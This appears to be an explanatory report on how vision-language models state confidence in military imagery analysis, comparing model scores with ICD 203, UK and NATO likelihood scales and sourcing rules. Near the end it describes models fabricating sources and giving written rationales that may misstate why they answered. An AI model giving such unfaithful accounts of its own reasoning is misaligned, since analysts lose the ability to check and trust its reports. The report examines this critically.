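# Calibration and uncertainty reporting for vision-language models in military imagery analysis

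## What imagery analysts report and what a vision-language model gives them

Imagery analysts in intelligence work turn pictures from satellites, aircraft and drones into reports about what is on the ground. In the United States, much of this work falls to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA). Since 2017, when the Pentagon began its AI programme Maven, software has helped analysts find objects in these images. A newer kind of software, the vision-language model (VLM), takes an image and a question and answers in ordinary sentences, sometimes with a stated level of confidence. Human analysts work under written rules for stating confidence. Whether a model's stated confidence means anything comparable depends largely on its calibration, which is how closely that confidence matches the share of its answers that are right.

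### One picture, from tasking to report

Markham (2026), testifying as NGA's deputy director, told Congress that the agency's mission is to "task, exploit, analyze, and disseminate" imagery. Tasking means pointing a satellite or aircraft at a place, and exploiting means getting information from the images it collects. Suppose a commander wants to know whether a missile unit has moved into a garrison. A collection manager schedules a satellite pass, and the image shows a vehicle park with about forty vehicles.

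Rear Adm. Michael Baker, NGA's associate director for operations, said in June 2026 that an analyst's first step is now to run computer vision over the image, as Grace Dille reported for the trade outlet MeriTalk. The software helps choose which images to look at, and the analyst works out what they mean.

Imagery analysts make claims at several levels. Detection establishes that something is there, for example that the dark shape at the north edge of the park is an object rather than a shadow. Classification puts the object in a broad group, here heavy wheeled vehicles. Identification names the type, in this case a missile launcher rather than a crane or a fuel truck of the same length. Finally, the analyst judges activity. The camouflage nets have come off since last week and support trucks have lined up beside the launcher, so the unit may be preparing to leave. Each claim depends on the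 ones before it, and the evidence usually gets weaker at each level.

The last step is dissemination, often as slides. Chris Parrett, who runs NGA's Rapid Capabilities Office, said at a July 2026 United States Geospatial Intelligence Foundation (USGIF) event, described in USGIF's *Mission Focus*, that imagery analysts spend a large share of their time building slides. The analysts' observations also go back into NGA's AI systems as data, Baker said, so a wrong identification that the analyst misses can persist beyond the report it appeared in.

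Agencies are bringing machines into this chain because of the volume of imagery. Bredenkamp (2026), NGA's director, told Congress that the data the agency takes in will more than triple by fiscal year 2032. According to Markham's testimony, automated tools already do about 30 percent of basic analytic work. But Gina Hurtado, who manages NGA's production programme ASPEN, said at the July event that computer vision models now produce far more detections than analysts can validate. Hurtado proposed having a second model check the detections, with people reviewing only the higher-confidence ones. What people review would then depend heavily on the confidence figure.

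### Kent's airfield

Wording claims of such different strength is an old problem. Sherman Kent, who headed the CIA's estimating office, began *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) with an officer briefing on a photo-reconnaissance mission. The officer points to a map and reports a new airfield whose longest runway is 10,000 feet. The officer then says it is "almost certainly a military airfield", and adds that the terrain would let the owners lengthen the runways and add the field to their system of strategic bases, which they probably will do sooner or later.

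Kent took the runway length as close to indisputable fact, since the camera had recorded it and the aircraft's position was precisely known. The airfield's military character is a judgment. Somebody knows whether the field is military, but the briefer has to infer it from signs: only military aircraft on the field, many of them in protected parking bays, and a support area like those at known bases. Kent reckoned that this evidence makes the case "90 percent of the way", so the sentence needs "almost certainly". The runway extension is an estimate with hardly any evidence behind it, and it may be impossible for anyone to know whether it will happen, because the owners may not have decided yet.

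Statements about the vehicle park divide in the same way. "A vehicle about thirteen metres long stands at the north edge" is an observation. "It is a missile launcher" is a judgment from circumstantial evidence, and "the unit will deploy this week" is an estimate of a decision its commander may not have made. A VLM can write all of this in one paragraph without marking where the observation stops.

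### How object detectors and VLMs work

Most of the military imagery software in the public record is an older type, the object detector. People label the objects in a large stock of images, developers train a model on the labels, and the model then marks what it finds in new images. Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth, Bredenkamp's predecessor at NGA, described much the same sequence in GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis*. A typical detector outputs a box around each object, a class from a fixed list, and a score between 0 and 1. The user sets a cutoff and sees only the detections that score above it. If the list includes "truck" but not "missile launcher", the detector either labels a launcher as a truck, perhaps with a score of 0.87, or does not report it.

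A VLM has no such list. In the usual design, described by Weng, Pang and Xia (2025) in *Vision-Language Modeling Meets Remote Sensing*, a vision encoder compresses the image into a set of numbers, a connector translates those numbers into the form a language model uses to represent words, and the language model processes them together with the question. (Researchers also use the name VLM for models such as CLIP, which score how well a caption fits an image but don't generate text.) *Resuming Vision-Language Inference across Onboard Interruptions* (2026) describes the same process at run time. The encoder cuts the image into patches and turns them into visual tokens, and the language model then produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

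At each step the model assigns a probability to every token it could write next, given the image *x*, the question *q* and whatever it has written so far. The probability of a whole answer of *L* tokens is the product of the steps:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_L \mid x,q)=\prod_{j=1}^{L}P(w_j \mid x,q,w_1,\dots,w_{j-1})$$

Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the words in reference captions. In the objective that Weng and colleagues give, each caption word adds −log *P* to the loss, so a word assigned a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1, and one assigned 0.1 adds 2.3. The model is trained to match the captions' wording, and whether a vehicle really is a launcher affects the loss only to the extent that the caption writers identified it correctly.

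Weng and colleagues add that developers usually freeze the encoder and the language model during this first stage and train only the connector. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 120 datasets in *Data-Driven Vision-Language Models for Remote Sensing* and found that the main way to build a capable model for overhead imagery is now to fine-tune a general-purpose VLM, that is, to train it further on satellite and aerial pictures with text. Much of how such a model words its answers, including how it expresses confidence, therefore predates its training on overhead images.

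Because a VLM writes free text, it can answer that a vehicle is a launcher and may be a decoy. A detector with a fixed list of labels cannot do this unless the list includes "decoy". But a VLM can also describe a crew standing beside the vehicle when the image shows no crew. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a statement that the image does not support.

### What "90% confident" could mean

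Suppose an analyst gives a VLM the picture of the vehicle park and asks what is in it. The model answers that one vehicle is a missile launcher, "90% confident". The figure looks like Kent's. It could mean several things, and one can easily be true without the others.

One candidate is the token probability. Suppose the model assigned 0.62 to the word "missile" and spread the rest over "fuel", "crane" and other possibilities. After writing "missile launcher", it reached the confidence figure and assigned 0.5 to "90", 0.3 to "95" and the rest to other numbers. The analyst reads "90" because it was the most likely next token, and does not see the 0.62 unless someone extracts it. The 0.62 is also not quite what the analyst wants, because it is the probability of a word rather than of its meaning. If the model splits its probability between "missile launcher" and "transporter erector launcher",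 two names for the same vehicle, each name gets a lower probability than their shared meaning should have.

The written figure, which researchers call verbalized confidence, may instead be a phrase learned from text. People often write "90% confident", and a language model can learn where the phrase belongs without learning to estimate the probability. People also don't always agree on what such phrases mean. Kent recalled a 1951 estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". He had in mind odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but the colleagues who had agreed to the wording had meant anything from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20. He proposed a table that tied words to odds, with "almost certain" at 93 percent, give or take about 6. Today's directive on analytic standards, ICD 203, has its own seven-step scale. A number leaves less room for misunderstanding than "serious possibility",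 but only if it reflects how likely the model is to be right. A phrase learned from text can still track how often the model is right, but measurement is needed to show whether it does.

The analyst would like the 90% to be a frequency, meaning that the model is right about nine times in ten when it states 90%. No single answer can show this, since the vehicle either is a launcher or is not. Testing it requires a set of past answers that someone has checked against the truth, from cases similar to the current one. If the model's 90% answers are right nine times in ten on street scenes, that is little reason to expect the same on launchers under camouflage nets.

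It is also unclear which claim the 90% applies to. The model's sentence implies that a vehicle is there, that it is of a certain type, and perhaps that it is the only one of that type in the park. Zhou and colleagues sort VLM tasks by how researchers score them. Researchers mark answers to factual questions right or wrong. They score object locations by how far the model's box overlaps the true one, as they do with detectors, and captions by similarity to reference texts, because many different descriptions of an image can be valid. A confidence figure needs a claim that can turn out true or false, such as "One vehicle is a missile launcher." A paragraph describing the whole park makes many such claims, so a single figure at the end of it has no clear meaning.

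### Calibration and accuracy

Suppose someone checks 500 of the model's answers about vehicles against what was actually on the ground and groups them by the confidence the model stated. The figures here are invented.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 58 | 58% |
| 80% | 150 | 102 | 68% |
| 90% | 250 | 185 | 74% |

The model is close to calibrated at 60% but overconfident by 16 points at 90%, so its launcher answer, given at 90%, has about a three in four chance of being right. Plotting the last column against the first gives a reliability diagram, and the expected calibration error is a common summary of the gaps between the two columns.

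Accuracy is different from calibration. The model got 345 of the 500 answers right, so its accuracy is 69 percent. If its developers relabelled the three groups as 58%, 68% and 74%, its calibration on these answers would be perfect, but the answers and the accuracy would stay the same. A model that is right 95 percent of the time and always assigns 75% confidence is accurate but badly calibrated. A model that assigns 69% confidence to every answer and is right 69 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence figures don't help analysts decide which answers to check.

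Hurtado proposed showing people only the higher-confidence computer vision detections. If the same rule were applied to these answers with a cutoff at 90%, analysts would see 250 of them, including 65 wrong ones, and would not see the 160 correct answers in the lower-confidence groups.

### VLMs in imagery work in 2026

Public statements about NGA's operational work in 2026 are mostly about computer vision. According to Markham's testimony, NGA Maven, the part of the programme that analyses imagery, has more than 30,000 active users. Markham and Bredenkamp both describe automatic object detection in their testimony, and neither mentions VLMs. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, an undated page on NGA's website, describes reasoning and search features built on generative AI (models that produce new text or images) as still to come. Classified work may be further along.

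While still director, Whitworth told a conference that NGA wanted to ask questions about places and get answers that combine text and images, which is roughly what a VLM does. *NGA to Roll Out Generative AI for Geospatial Data Analysis* (Smith, 2025) reported that in May 2025 the agency was preparing to give generative AI to analysts, managers and support staff. The new Rapid Capabilities Office has since taken on the quick prototyping of commercial computer vision and large language models, according to ISS Tracker's *National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to open programs to more vendors*. NGA will use models built by others, since it "neither has the time nor the expertise" to build frontier models from scratch, as Markham said in May 2026 (SpaceWatch.Global, *GEOINT 2026*, 2026). In a speech that same week, Bredenkamp promised a "blueprint" for an "AI first" agency and said that people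 would stay in the loop on the decisions that matter most (Breaking Defense, *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT*, 2026). In mid-June Baker was still describing the blueprint as forthcoming.

A VLM has, however, read overhead imagery aboard a satellite, in a civilian demonstration. *NAVI-Orbital* (2026), by Juan Delfa Victoria and colleagues, describes a run on 16 April 2026 in which Google's Gemma 3 classified and described scenes entirely on board, the first such run its authors know of. Nield (2026), in *In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing*, confirms that Gemma 3 is a VLM and identifies the satellite as YAM-9, operated by Loft Orbital. The software came from Loft and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Earlier satellites carried simpler AI, such as the filter on Phi-Sat-1 that discarded cloudy images.

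In ground tests, the system sorted 7,960 images into categories such as beach, mountain and residential area with 88.2 percent accuracy. By July it had made two live captures in orbit. Telling a beach from a mountain is much easier than telling a launcher from a crane. The accuracy figure also doesn't indicate whether the model was less confident about the 12 percent it got wrong.

Some machine output already reaches NGA's customers without passing through an analyst. Jamison (2025), in *NGA Adopts Standardized Disclosure for AI-Generated Intel*, reported that the agency attaches a standard notice to every "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) product that no human has touched. The notice identifies the type of AI used, so a commander can learn from it how the product was made but not how likely it is to be right. Panellists at the July 2026 event observed that traditional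 intelligence products include statements of confidence, source reliability and uncertainty, while AI tools generally do not provide them. They wanted a framework for AI output similar to the directives that already bind human analysts.

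## What the written standards require of likelihood and confidence statements

Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) sets the analytic standards for all US intelligence agencies, including NGA. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) first issued it in 2007. According to ODNI's web page *IC Analytic Standards*, the director approved revised versions in January 2015 and June 2023. Like ICD 203, the British and NATO standards separate the likelihood of a claim from the soundness of its basis, whereas a model's "90% confident" combines the two in one figure.

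### Likelihood and confidence in ICD 203

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the full text of ICD 203, covers uncertainty in the second of its nine tradecraft standards. Analysts should state how likely an event or development is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgment. For likelihood, they must choose from two rows of seven paired terms. For example, "likely" and its counterpart "probable" both mean 55 to 80 percent. Analysts are supposed to stay within one row, and if they mix rows, they must add a note that the paired terms mean the same thing.

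Confidence can rest on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and the analyst's understanding of the topic. Analysts who express confidence as a level, such as "high confidence", must not state a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that the unit will very likely deploy" breaks this rule. A reader could take "high" as strengthening "very likely" or as describing the evidence.

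Analysts should also explain the sources of uncertainty, such as the type, age and amount of information or gaps in knowledge, and how far the judgment depends on assumptions. Where appropriate, they should name indicators that would change the judgment. In the vehicle park, the analyst might write that netting covers the rear of the vehicle, that the image is six hours old and that the judgment assumes the unit has not put out decoys. The analyst might also name a raised launch tube on the next satellite pass as an indicator.

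These requirements apply to "major analytic judgments". An analyst who counts forty trucks doesn't need to state a probability for each truck, but probably does need to state one when identifying one of them as a missile launcher.

### The British and NATO scales

British analysts use a "probability yardstick" from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the office that sets their professional standards. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) lists the yardstick's seven approximate ranges. NATO's doctrine on intelligence procedures, AJP-2.1, has five ranges.

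| ICD 203 | UK yardstick | NATO |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance / remote, 1–5% | remote chance, above 0 to 5% | highly unlikely, under 10% |
| very unlikely / highly improbable, 5–20% | highly unlikely, 10–20% | – |
| unlikely / improbable, 20–45% | unlikely, 25–35% | unlikely, 10–40% |
| roughly even chance / roughly even odds, 45–55% | realistic possibility, 40% to under 50% | even chance, 40–60% |
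| likely / probable, 55–80% | likely or probable, 55–75% | likely, 60–90% |
| very likely / highly probable, 80–95% | highly likely, 80–90% | – |
| almost certain / nearly certain, 95–99% | almost certain, 95% to under 100% | highly likely, over 90% |

Allies can misread each other's reports because their standards define the same terms differently. "Highly likely" means 80 to 90 percent in a British report and more than 90 percent in a NATO one. A probability of 90 percent is "very likely" under the American standard, "highly likely" under the British one and only "likely" under NATO's. The British yardstick also has gaps between its bands, so a probability of exactly 50 percent strictly has no term. Adjacent American bands share endpoints, so 80 percent can be either "likely" or "very likely".

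Both PHIA and NATO add a confidence rating of high, moderate or low. British analysts base theirs on an evaluation tool that covers the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. They then write a statement of the remaining uncertainty, its effect and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. Under NATO's definitions, high confidence requires good information and evidence from multiple collection capabilities. Moderate confidence covers evidence that is open to several interpretations, or is plausible but lacks correlation. Low confidence means the information is fragmentary or comes from collection of dubious reliability.

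A VLM's reading of one satellite image cannot be rated high confidence under NATO's definition, whatever figure the model outputs, because the evidence comes from a single collection capability.

### What a model's score leaves out

Machine-learning engineers use "confidence" for what intelligence analysts call likelihood. A detector's score of 0.87 for a vehicle, or a VLM's "90% confident", is at best an estimate of the chance that the identification is right. An analyst who copied it into a report as "high confidence" would wrongly present it as a judgment about the supporting evidence.

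A model can give two images the same score, such as 75 percent for "launcher", even when they warrant different levels of analytic confidence. The first image, taken at noon from almost overhead, might show every wheel of a vehicle whose chassis the army uses for both launchers and cranes. In the second, haze and netting might hide half the vehicle. More pictures of the first vehicle from the same angle would hardly change the score, while a clear picture of the second might raise it to 95 percent or lower it to 10. PHIA counts this susceptibility to change as part of analytic confidence, but the score does not show it.

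The score also doesn't strictly comply as a likelihood statement, because ICD 203 calls for one of its listed terms and a bare "90%" isn't one. Converting the number to the matching term, "very likely", may be wrong. In the invented test of 500 answers, the model was right only 74 percent of the time when it stated 90%, so the right term there is "likely".

An analyst could rewrite the launcher answer like this:

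> The vehicle at the north edge of the park is likely a missile launcher. We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on one image, netting hides the rear of the vehicle, and nobody has tested the model on vehicles under netting.

To state how likely it is that a vehicle is a launcher, the analyst needs the model's record on similar claims, and it helps to know how common launchers are among vehicles of this kind. The analyst bases the confidence statement on other information, such as the age and quality of the image, the viewing angle, any corroboration from another source and how closely the model's test images resembled this one. ICD 203 and its companion on sourcing, ICD 206, have further rules on describing sources and weighing alternatives, such as the vehicle being a decoy.

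A VLM could write both sentences itself. It can detect the netting in the image, but it cannot determine whether a radio intercept supports the identification, or how it performed in tests, unless someone supplies those facts. Without them, its "low confidence" may be only a learned phrase.

### Undefined confidence levels

American agencies have not agreed on what their confidence levels mean. A research paper from the National Intelligence University, which ODNI (2024) released after a freedom-of-information request, traces the problem to the 2007 version of ICD 203, which required analysts to state a level of confidence but did not define the levels. Most agencies adopted high, moderate and low but disagreed about the criteria. All of them put the quality of sources first, and some also weighed the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception.

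Senior readers complained that the statements confused them. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, told staff to state probability and confidence separately in the President's Daily Brief, and the 2015 directive extended this rule to all agencies. The argument continued, and agencies were still issuing new guidance in December 2018, a few months before the university's researchers finished their work. Analysts seemed to be choosing "moderate" confidence by default. The researchers listed four options: improve the guidance, rebuild the concept of confidence, replace it or do nothing. The current directive still doesn't define high, moderate and low confidence.

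*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) cites the January 2017 report by US agencies on Russian interference in the 2016 election. The report included a guide to probability terms, but its key judgments used none of them. The CIA and FBI had "high confidence" that Putin had wanted to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Readers could not tell whether the agencies disagreed about how likely the claim was or about the strength of the evidence.

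Likelihood and confidence aren't fully independent either. The paper that ODNI released gives an invented example in which analysts have low confidence in their judgment that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade Freedonia tomorrow. The researchers call this pairing nonsensical because thin evidence cannot support near certainty. Similarly, if a model gives 98 percent to "launcher" on a blurred image in which an experienced analyst can make out only a long dark shape, the analyst has reason to distrust that figure.

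### How readers understand probability words

A scale helps only if readers understand its words as intended, and experiments show that many don't. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) compared the American scale with an older British one and found that the two scales differed on every phrase. Neither was based on systematic research into how people interpret the words.

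Ho and colleagues tried to build a better scale from analysts' own usage, with a method that the psychologist Thomas Wallsten and colleagues had developed. Thirty-four Canadian intelligence analysts rated how well each of eleven probabilities, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten, could stand in for a phrase such as "very likely". The ratings for each phrase form a curve, called a membership function, which peaks at the probability that fits the phrase best. One phrase's band ends and the next begins where their curves cross. Ho and colleagues then checked the results against 27 British analysts and found that scales built this way worked better than the official ones. The samples were small but consisted of working analysts.

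*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested the ICD 203 terms on 924 members of the public, most of them Australian. Participants read sentences from US intelligence reports and gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writers had in mind. With no guide to the terms, their ranges overlapped the official bands by 32 percent on average. The overlap rose to 66 percent when the text gave the band in brackets after the term, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". A link to the full table, or a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the term, helped much less. Many participants probably never looked at the table or the box. In an earlier study of climate reports by David Budescu and colleagues, participants opened the linked table only about one time in eight.

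Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, ran a similar test on NATO's scale with 1,202 people in Canada and the United States. Everyone read a forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians, for instance that it was "likely" that half of them would survive. The forecast gave the probability as a word, as the word's numerical range, or as both. Among people who had seen the full NATO table beforehand, 40 percent of those given only the word put their best estimate inside the right range, compared with 69 percent of those given only the range and 69 percent of those given both.

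When the forecast used only words, the median reader took both "likely" and "unlikely" to mean about 50 percent. The forecast's mention of half the civilians may have drawn some people towards that figure. But Mandel and Irwin repeated the analysis without the people who had answered 50, and the formats with numbers still did better than words alone.

Readers will understand a VLM's output more often if the software prints "likely (55–80%)" each time than if it prints "likely" and keeps the scale on a help page. This change is easy to make, but it doesn't improve the model's estimates.

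### Numbers and false precision

Agencies have long preferred to express likelihood in words rather than numbers. PHIA argues that numbers could make judgments look overly precise, since most judgments do not rest on quantitative data. The US National Intelligence Council made much the same argument in 2007, and Mark Lowenthal asked in a standard textbook what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance, apart from greater conviction.

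Readers can misunderstand likelihoods expressed in words. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro's government at about 30 percent. Their report to President Kennedy called it "a fair chance". Friedman and colleagues recount that the officer who wrote the report meant "not too good", but Kennedy took the phrase as favourable.

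Friedman and colleagues also tested whether finer distinctions carry information. They took 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers in a US government-funded tournament, rounded them to coarser scales and measured how much this reduced accuracy. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. A 60 percent forecast scores 0.16 if the event occurs and 0.36 if it doesn't.

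Rounding forecasts to the ICD 203 bands made the average score 0.7 percent worse. Rounding to three bins, roughly equivalent to high, moderate and low confidence, made it 11.8 percent worse, and rounding to two bins made it 31.4 percent worse. The best 2 percent of forecasters were affected more, with scores worsening by 6.1 percent on average even with the ICD 203 bands. The forecasts concerned political events, usually a few months ahead at most, so the figures may not carry over to identifying vehicles. They suggest that seven bands are precise enough for most people, and that using confidence levels in place of probabilities loses a good deal of accuracy.

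*Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a Cipher Brief article by a former analyst, argues that seven bands are already too many and proposes four. Of the thousands of assessments the analyst wrote or edited, only a tiny share used the ICD 203 framework, and colleagues spent time debating whether something was "likely" or "very likely". This is one person's experience, but even a scale that performs well in a tournament doesn't help if analysts ignore it.

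PHIA's objection is weaker when the number comes from counting. If someone has checked 250 of a model's answers and found 185 correct, the 74 percent is quantitative data with a known precision. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 69 to 79 percent, which fits inside "likely". With 25 checked answers, the range would be roughly 55 to 90 percent and extend into "very likely", and the analyst should say so. If nobody has checked the answers, a VLM's "90% confident" is the false precision that the agencies worry about.

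### How well calibrated human analysts are

Researchers have also compared analysts' likelihood statements with what happened later. The most favourable results come from Canada. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, collected 1,514 forecasts from one unit's reports between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts had given each forecast a numerical probability, and subject experts determined the outcomes. If probabilities above 50 percent are counted as predictions that the event would happen, the analysts were right 94 percent of the time.

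Their stated probabilities were typically 12.7 percentage points away from the observed frequencies, mostly because they were too cautious. Mandel and Barnes tried a correction that pushes each forecast *f* away from 50 percent:

$$t=\frac{f^{a}}{f^{a}+(1-f)^{a}}$$

With *a* set at 2.2, a forecast of 75 percent becomes about 92 percent, and the typical gap fell to 4.2 points. Mandel and Barnes chose 2.2 because it worked best on these same forecasts, so the gain on new ones might be smaller. The study left out forecasts with unclear outcomes and those that used words like "could" without a number. When they added each group back with assumed values, the Brier score rose from 0.074 to 0.090 and 0.097, which is still good. Their *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017) reports the same pattern of good calibration and underconfidence in 2,013 forecasts stated in words.

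By contrast, Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found that military officers and civilian officials were overconfident. At four military colleges in North America and Europe, 1,894 of them made 63,130 probability judgments about current facts and future events. When they gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true 58 percent of the time. If they had made every judgment with less certainty, 96 percent of them would have scored better. They were especially prone to false positives, and were similarly biased whether they answered in words or in numbers. Two minutes of training reduced their overconfidence significantly.

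Friedman's participants gave intuitive answers to a survey, and most were not intelligence analysts, whereas the Canadian forecasts came from finished reports by specialists in one office. Part of the gap between the results may come from the work that goes into a report, although Friedman also cites smaller studies of American intelligence forecasts that found overconfidence in some areas. None of this research measured how often imagery analysts are right when they call a vehicle "likely" a launcher. That figure is needed to show whether a VLM is better or worse calibrated than an analyst, and Mandel and Barnes note that intelligence organisations seldom track accuracy even for forecasts.

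### "Reasonable certainty" in targeting

The wording changes again if the launcher becomes a target. US rules of engagement usually require positive identification before an attack. The card that American ground troops carried into Iraq in 2003 defined this as "reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target". This standard covers more than the type of vehicle. A missile launcher is almost by definition military, but a correctly identified fuel truck may belong to an army or a farmer.

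Neither "reasonable certainty" nor "near certainty" has an agreed numerical value. Near certainty is the stricter standard, which the Obama administration set in 2013 for strikes on terrorist suspects outside areas of active hostilities. It resembles ICD 203's "nearly certain" in wording, but that term's range of 95 to 99 percent applies to analytic products and does not define the targeting standard. Courts have a similar problem with "reasonable doubt". Ho and colleagues observe that legal explanations of the phrase rely on other vague words such as "firmly convinced", partly because a figure like 90 percent could impose more accountability and expose errors.

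A better reason for leaving the term open is that a crew under fire and a planner with two weeks to study a building can't reasonably work to the same figure. But software requires a numerical threshold. A developer who has a system mark a vehicle as "identified" whenever the model's score passes 0.9 has in effect chosen a value for reasonable certainty, perhaps without a commander or a lawyer discussing it. Relying on a person's own sense of certainty is not obviously safer, given that nearly three quarters of the people in Friedman's study were serving military personnel.

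## What the written standards require of sources, assumptions and alternative explanations

An analyst who has low confidence in the launcher identification must also tell the reader what the identification is based on. Four of ICD 203's nine tradecraft standards apply here. Standard 1 covers sources and methods, standard 3 the separation of information from judgment, standard 4 alternative explanations, and standard 7 changes from earlier reports. ODNI's ICD 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, adds rules for citing and describing sources. Neither directive mentions AI, and both are written as if a person reads the evidence and writes the report, although a VLM can now do part of each job.

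### Source, method or analyst

ICD 206 defines a source broadly, as an originator or a "discrete parcel of data or information" that contributes to the basis for analysis. Its examples include people, database records and tweets, so the definition easily covers a VLM's answer about the vehicle park. If the analyst treats the answer as a source, the report needs an endnote with the originator, the date and an identifier that lets a reader find the item again. It also needs a source descriptor, a short account of what makes the source more or less credible. ICD 206 requires an agency to keep a record of any source material it does not store systematically, such as a chat transcript, for at least a year. For a VLM, that record would include the image, the prompt and the full answer, because the same prompt may produce a different answer later.

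A report that cites both the satellite image and the model's reading of it seems to have two pieces of evidence, but that reading is based only on the image. ICD 206 discourages this double counting by telling analysts to cite the most original source that presents the information in usable form, which here is the image.

The model could instead count as a method. Standard 1 requires analysts to describe their methodologies as well as their sources, and a VLM would be treated like the tool used to measure the vehicle's length as thirteen metres. The analyst would cite the image and explain how they used the model and how often it errs. They would also be responsible for the judgment and should be able to defend it from the image.

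The directives give their duties to people, although one could argue that all nine standards should apply directly to a VLM that does an analyst's work by writing "this is likely a missile launcher, and the unit may be preparing to leave." ICD 203, for instance, requires agency heads to train analysts every year, and it provides an ombuds to hear their concerns. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (ICD 505, 2025) explicitly keeps intelligence personnel responsible for analysis that draws on AI and requires that they be able to challenge or reject the AI's output.

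A vision-language model is best described as a method while the analyst using it has the image open. But if NGA sends out a machine-written identification and an analyst elsewhere relies on it without seeing the image, the identification is that analyst's source. ICD 206 requires descriptors for intelligence sources to come from the source document, so the second analyst depends on whatever descriptors NGA's software attached.

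ICD 206 applies only to product types that agencies designate and that are based mainly on intelligence reports, diplomatic reports or public information. A quick imagery readout may fall outside it. The directive also requires agencies to flag new kinds of source that the usual citation elements don't suit, so that ODNI can consider a separate standard. In December 2024, ODNI issued a separate standard, ICS 206-01, for open-source and commercial data. It also covers generative AI tools, according to MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data AI Services Guidelines*. A sample citation in *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT with New Standard*, by the vendor Babel Street, gives both the platform and the prompt. In GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, Jason Barrett, the intelligence community's open-source executive, called the standard the first of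 several updates.

### A descriptor for the launcher

ICD 206 lists factors that a descriptor may cover, including accuracy, age, possible deception, bias and the technical details of collection. For the vehicle park, an analyst might write the following, with all details invented:

> The source is an electro-optical satellite image taken on 3 June at 08:10 local time, with an interpretability rating of 5 on a scale of 0 to 9. Netting covers the rear of the vehicle. At 14:20 an analyst gave the image to vision-language model A, version 3.2, with the prompt "Identify the vehicle in the marked box and state your confidence." The model returned "missile launcher, 90%". Of its 250 earlier vehicle identifications at 90%, 185 were right, but none of those images showed netting. The model often mistakes cranes for launchers when the boom is hidden. Nobody has tested it on decoys, which this unit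 has used before.

The interpretability rating shows how much detail a trained analyst could expect to see. The image time matters because a launcher can drive away in six hours. The version and the prompt let somebody else repeat the query. The prompt also shows whether the analyst led the model, since "Is this a missile launcher?" encourages a yes. The last two sentences explain why even the 74 percent in the test record may be too high.

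Software could fill in most of the descriptor from its own logs, but not the model's test record or known weaknesses. If nobody has tested the model on similar images, the descriptor should include that fact.

### Observation, assumption and judgment

Standard 3 requires a report to separate information from judgment, as Kent did with the airfield, and to identify assumptions, which ODNI defines as suppositions that frame or support an argument. Analysts must state an assumption when the argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the information, and explain how the judgment would change if the assumption were wrong. In the vehicle park, "launcher" depends on the assumption that there is a launch tube under the netting.

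In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024), a US government intelligence analyst then on a fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center, set out what a generative AI tool would have to do to meet standards 3 and 4. McMahon's example was a surveillance report that a suspected spy drove through stop lights and went the wrong way up a one-way street. A tool that summarises this as "drove evasively" has replaced the facts with an interpretation. To comply, it would have to quote the facts, cite the report, and only then offer counter-surveillance as a possible explanation, with a source for why such driving suggests it. If a later report showed that someone else was driving, the tool would have to revise its finding.

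These tests suit text better than pictures. A tool can quote a surveillance report word for word, and the analyst can compare the quotation with the original. An image contains no words to quote, so even "four axles visible" is the model's interpretation. The nearest equivalent is a box drawn on the image around each feature the model mentions, so the analyst can check for the axles. Hallucination is especially harmful under standard 3, because an invented crew beside the vehicle would appear in the report as information rather than as a doubtful judgment.

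A prompt can ask for observations, assumptions and judgments under separate headings, as McMahon suggests. Software can easily check that the headings are there, but a person has to look at the image to check that each item is under the right one. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, the intelligence staff of the US Air Force's 55th Wing asked more generally how anyone could verify that a large language model meets ICD 203's requirements on objectivity, political independence and traceability to sources, but the page gives no answer. They noted that such models sometimes fabricate sources and can give different outputs for identical inputs, and that nobody would trust a human analyst who behaved this way.

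### Why a written rationale may not explain the answer

Suppose the model adds "because the vehicle has four axles and a long cylindrical load". This looks like the reasoning that standard 3 wants. But consider the order in which the model wrote it. For an answer *a* followed by a rationale *r*, given image *x* and question *q*, the probability splits into two parts:

$$P(a,r \mid x,q)=P(a \mid x,q)\,P(r \mid x,q,a)$$

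The model output "launcher" before it generated any of the rationale, then generated words that plausibly follow "launcher, because". Perhaps most launchers in its training images stood on a certain kind of concrete pad, and the pad led to the answer. In that case, the sentence about axles would misstate why the model answered as it did, even if it were true of the image.

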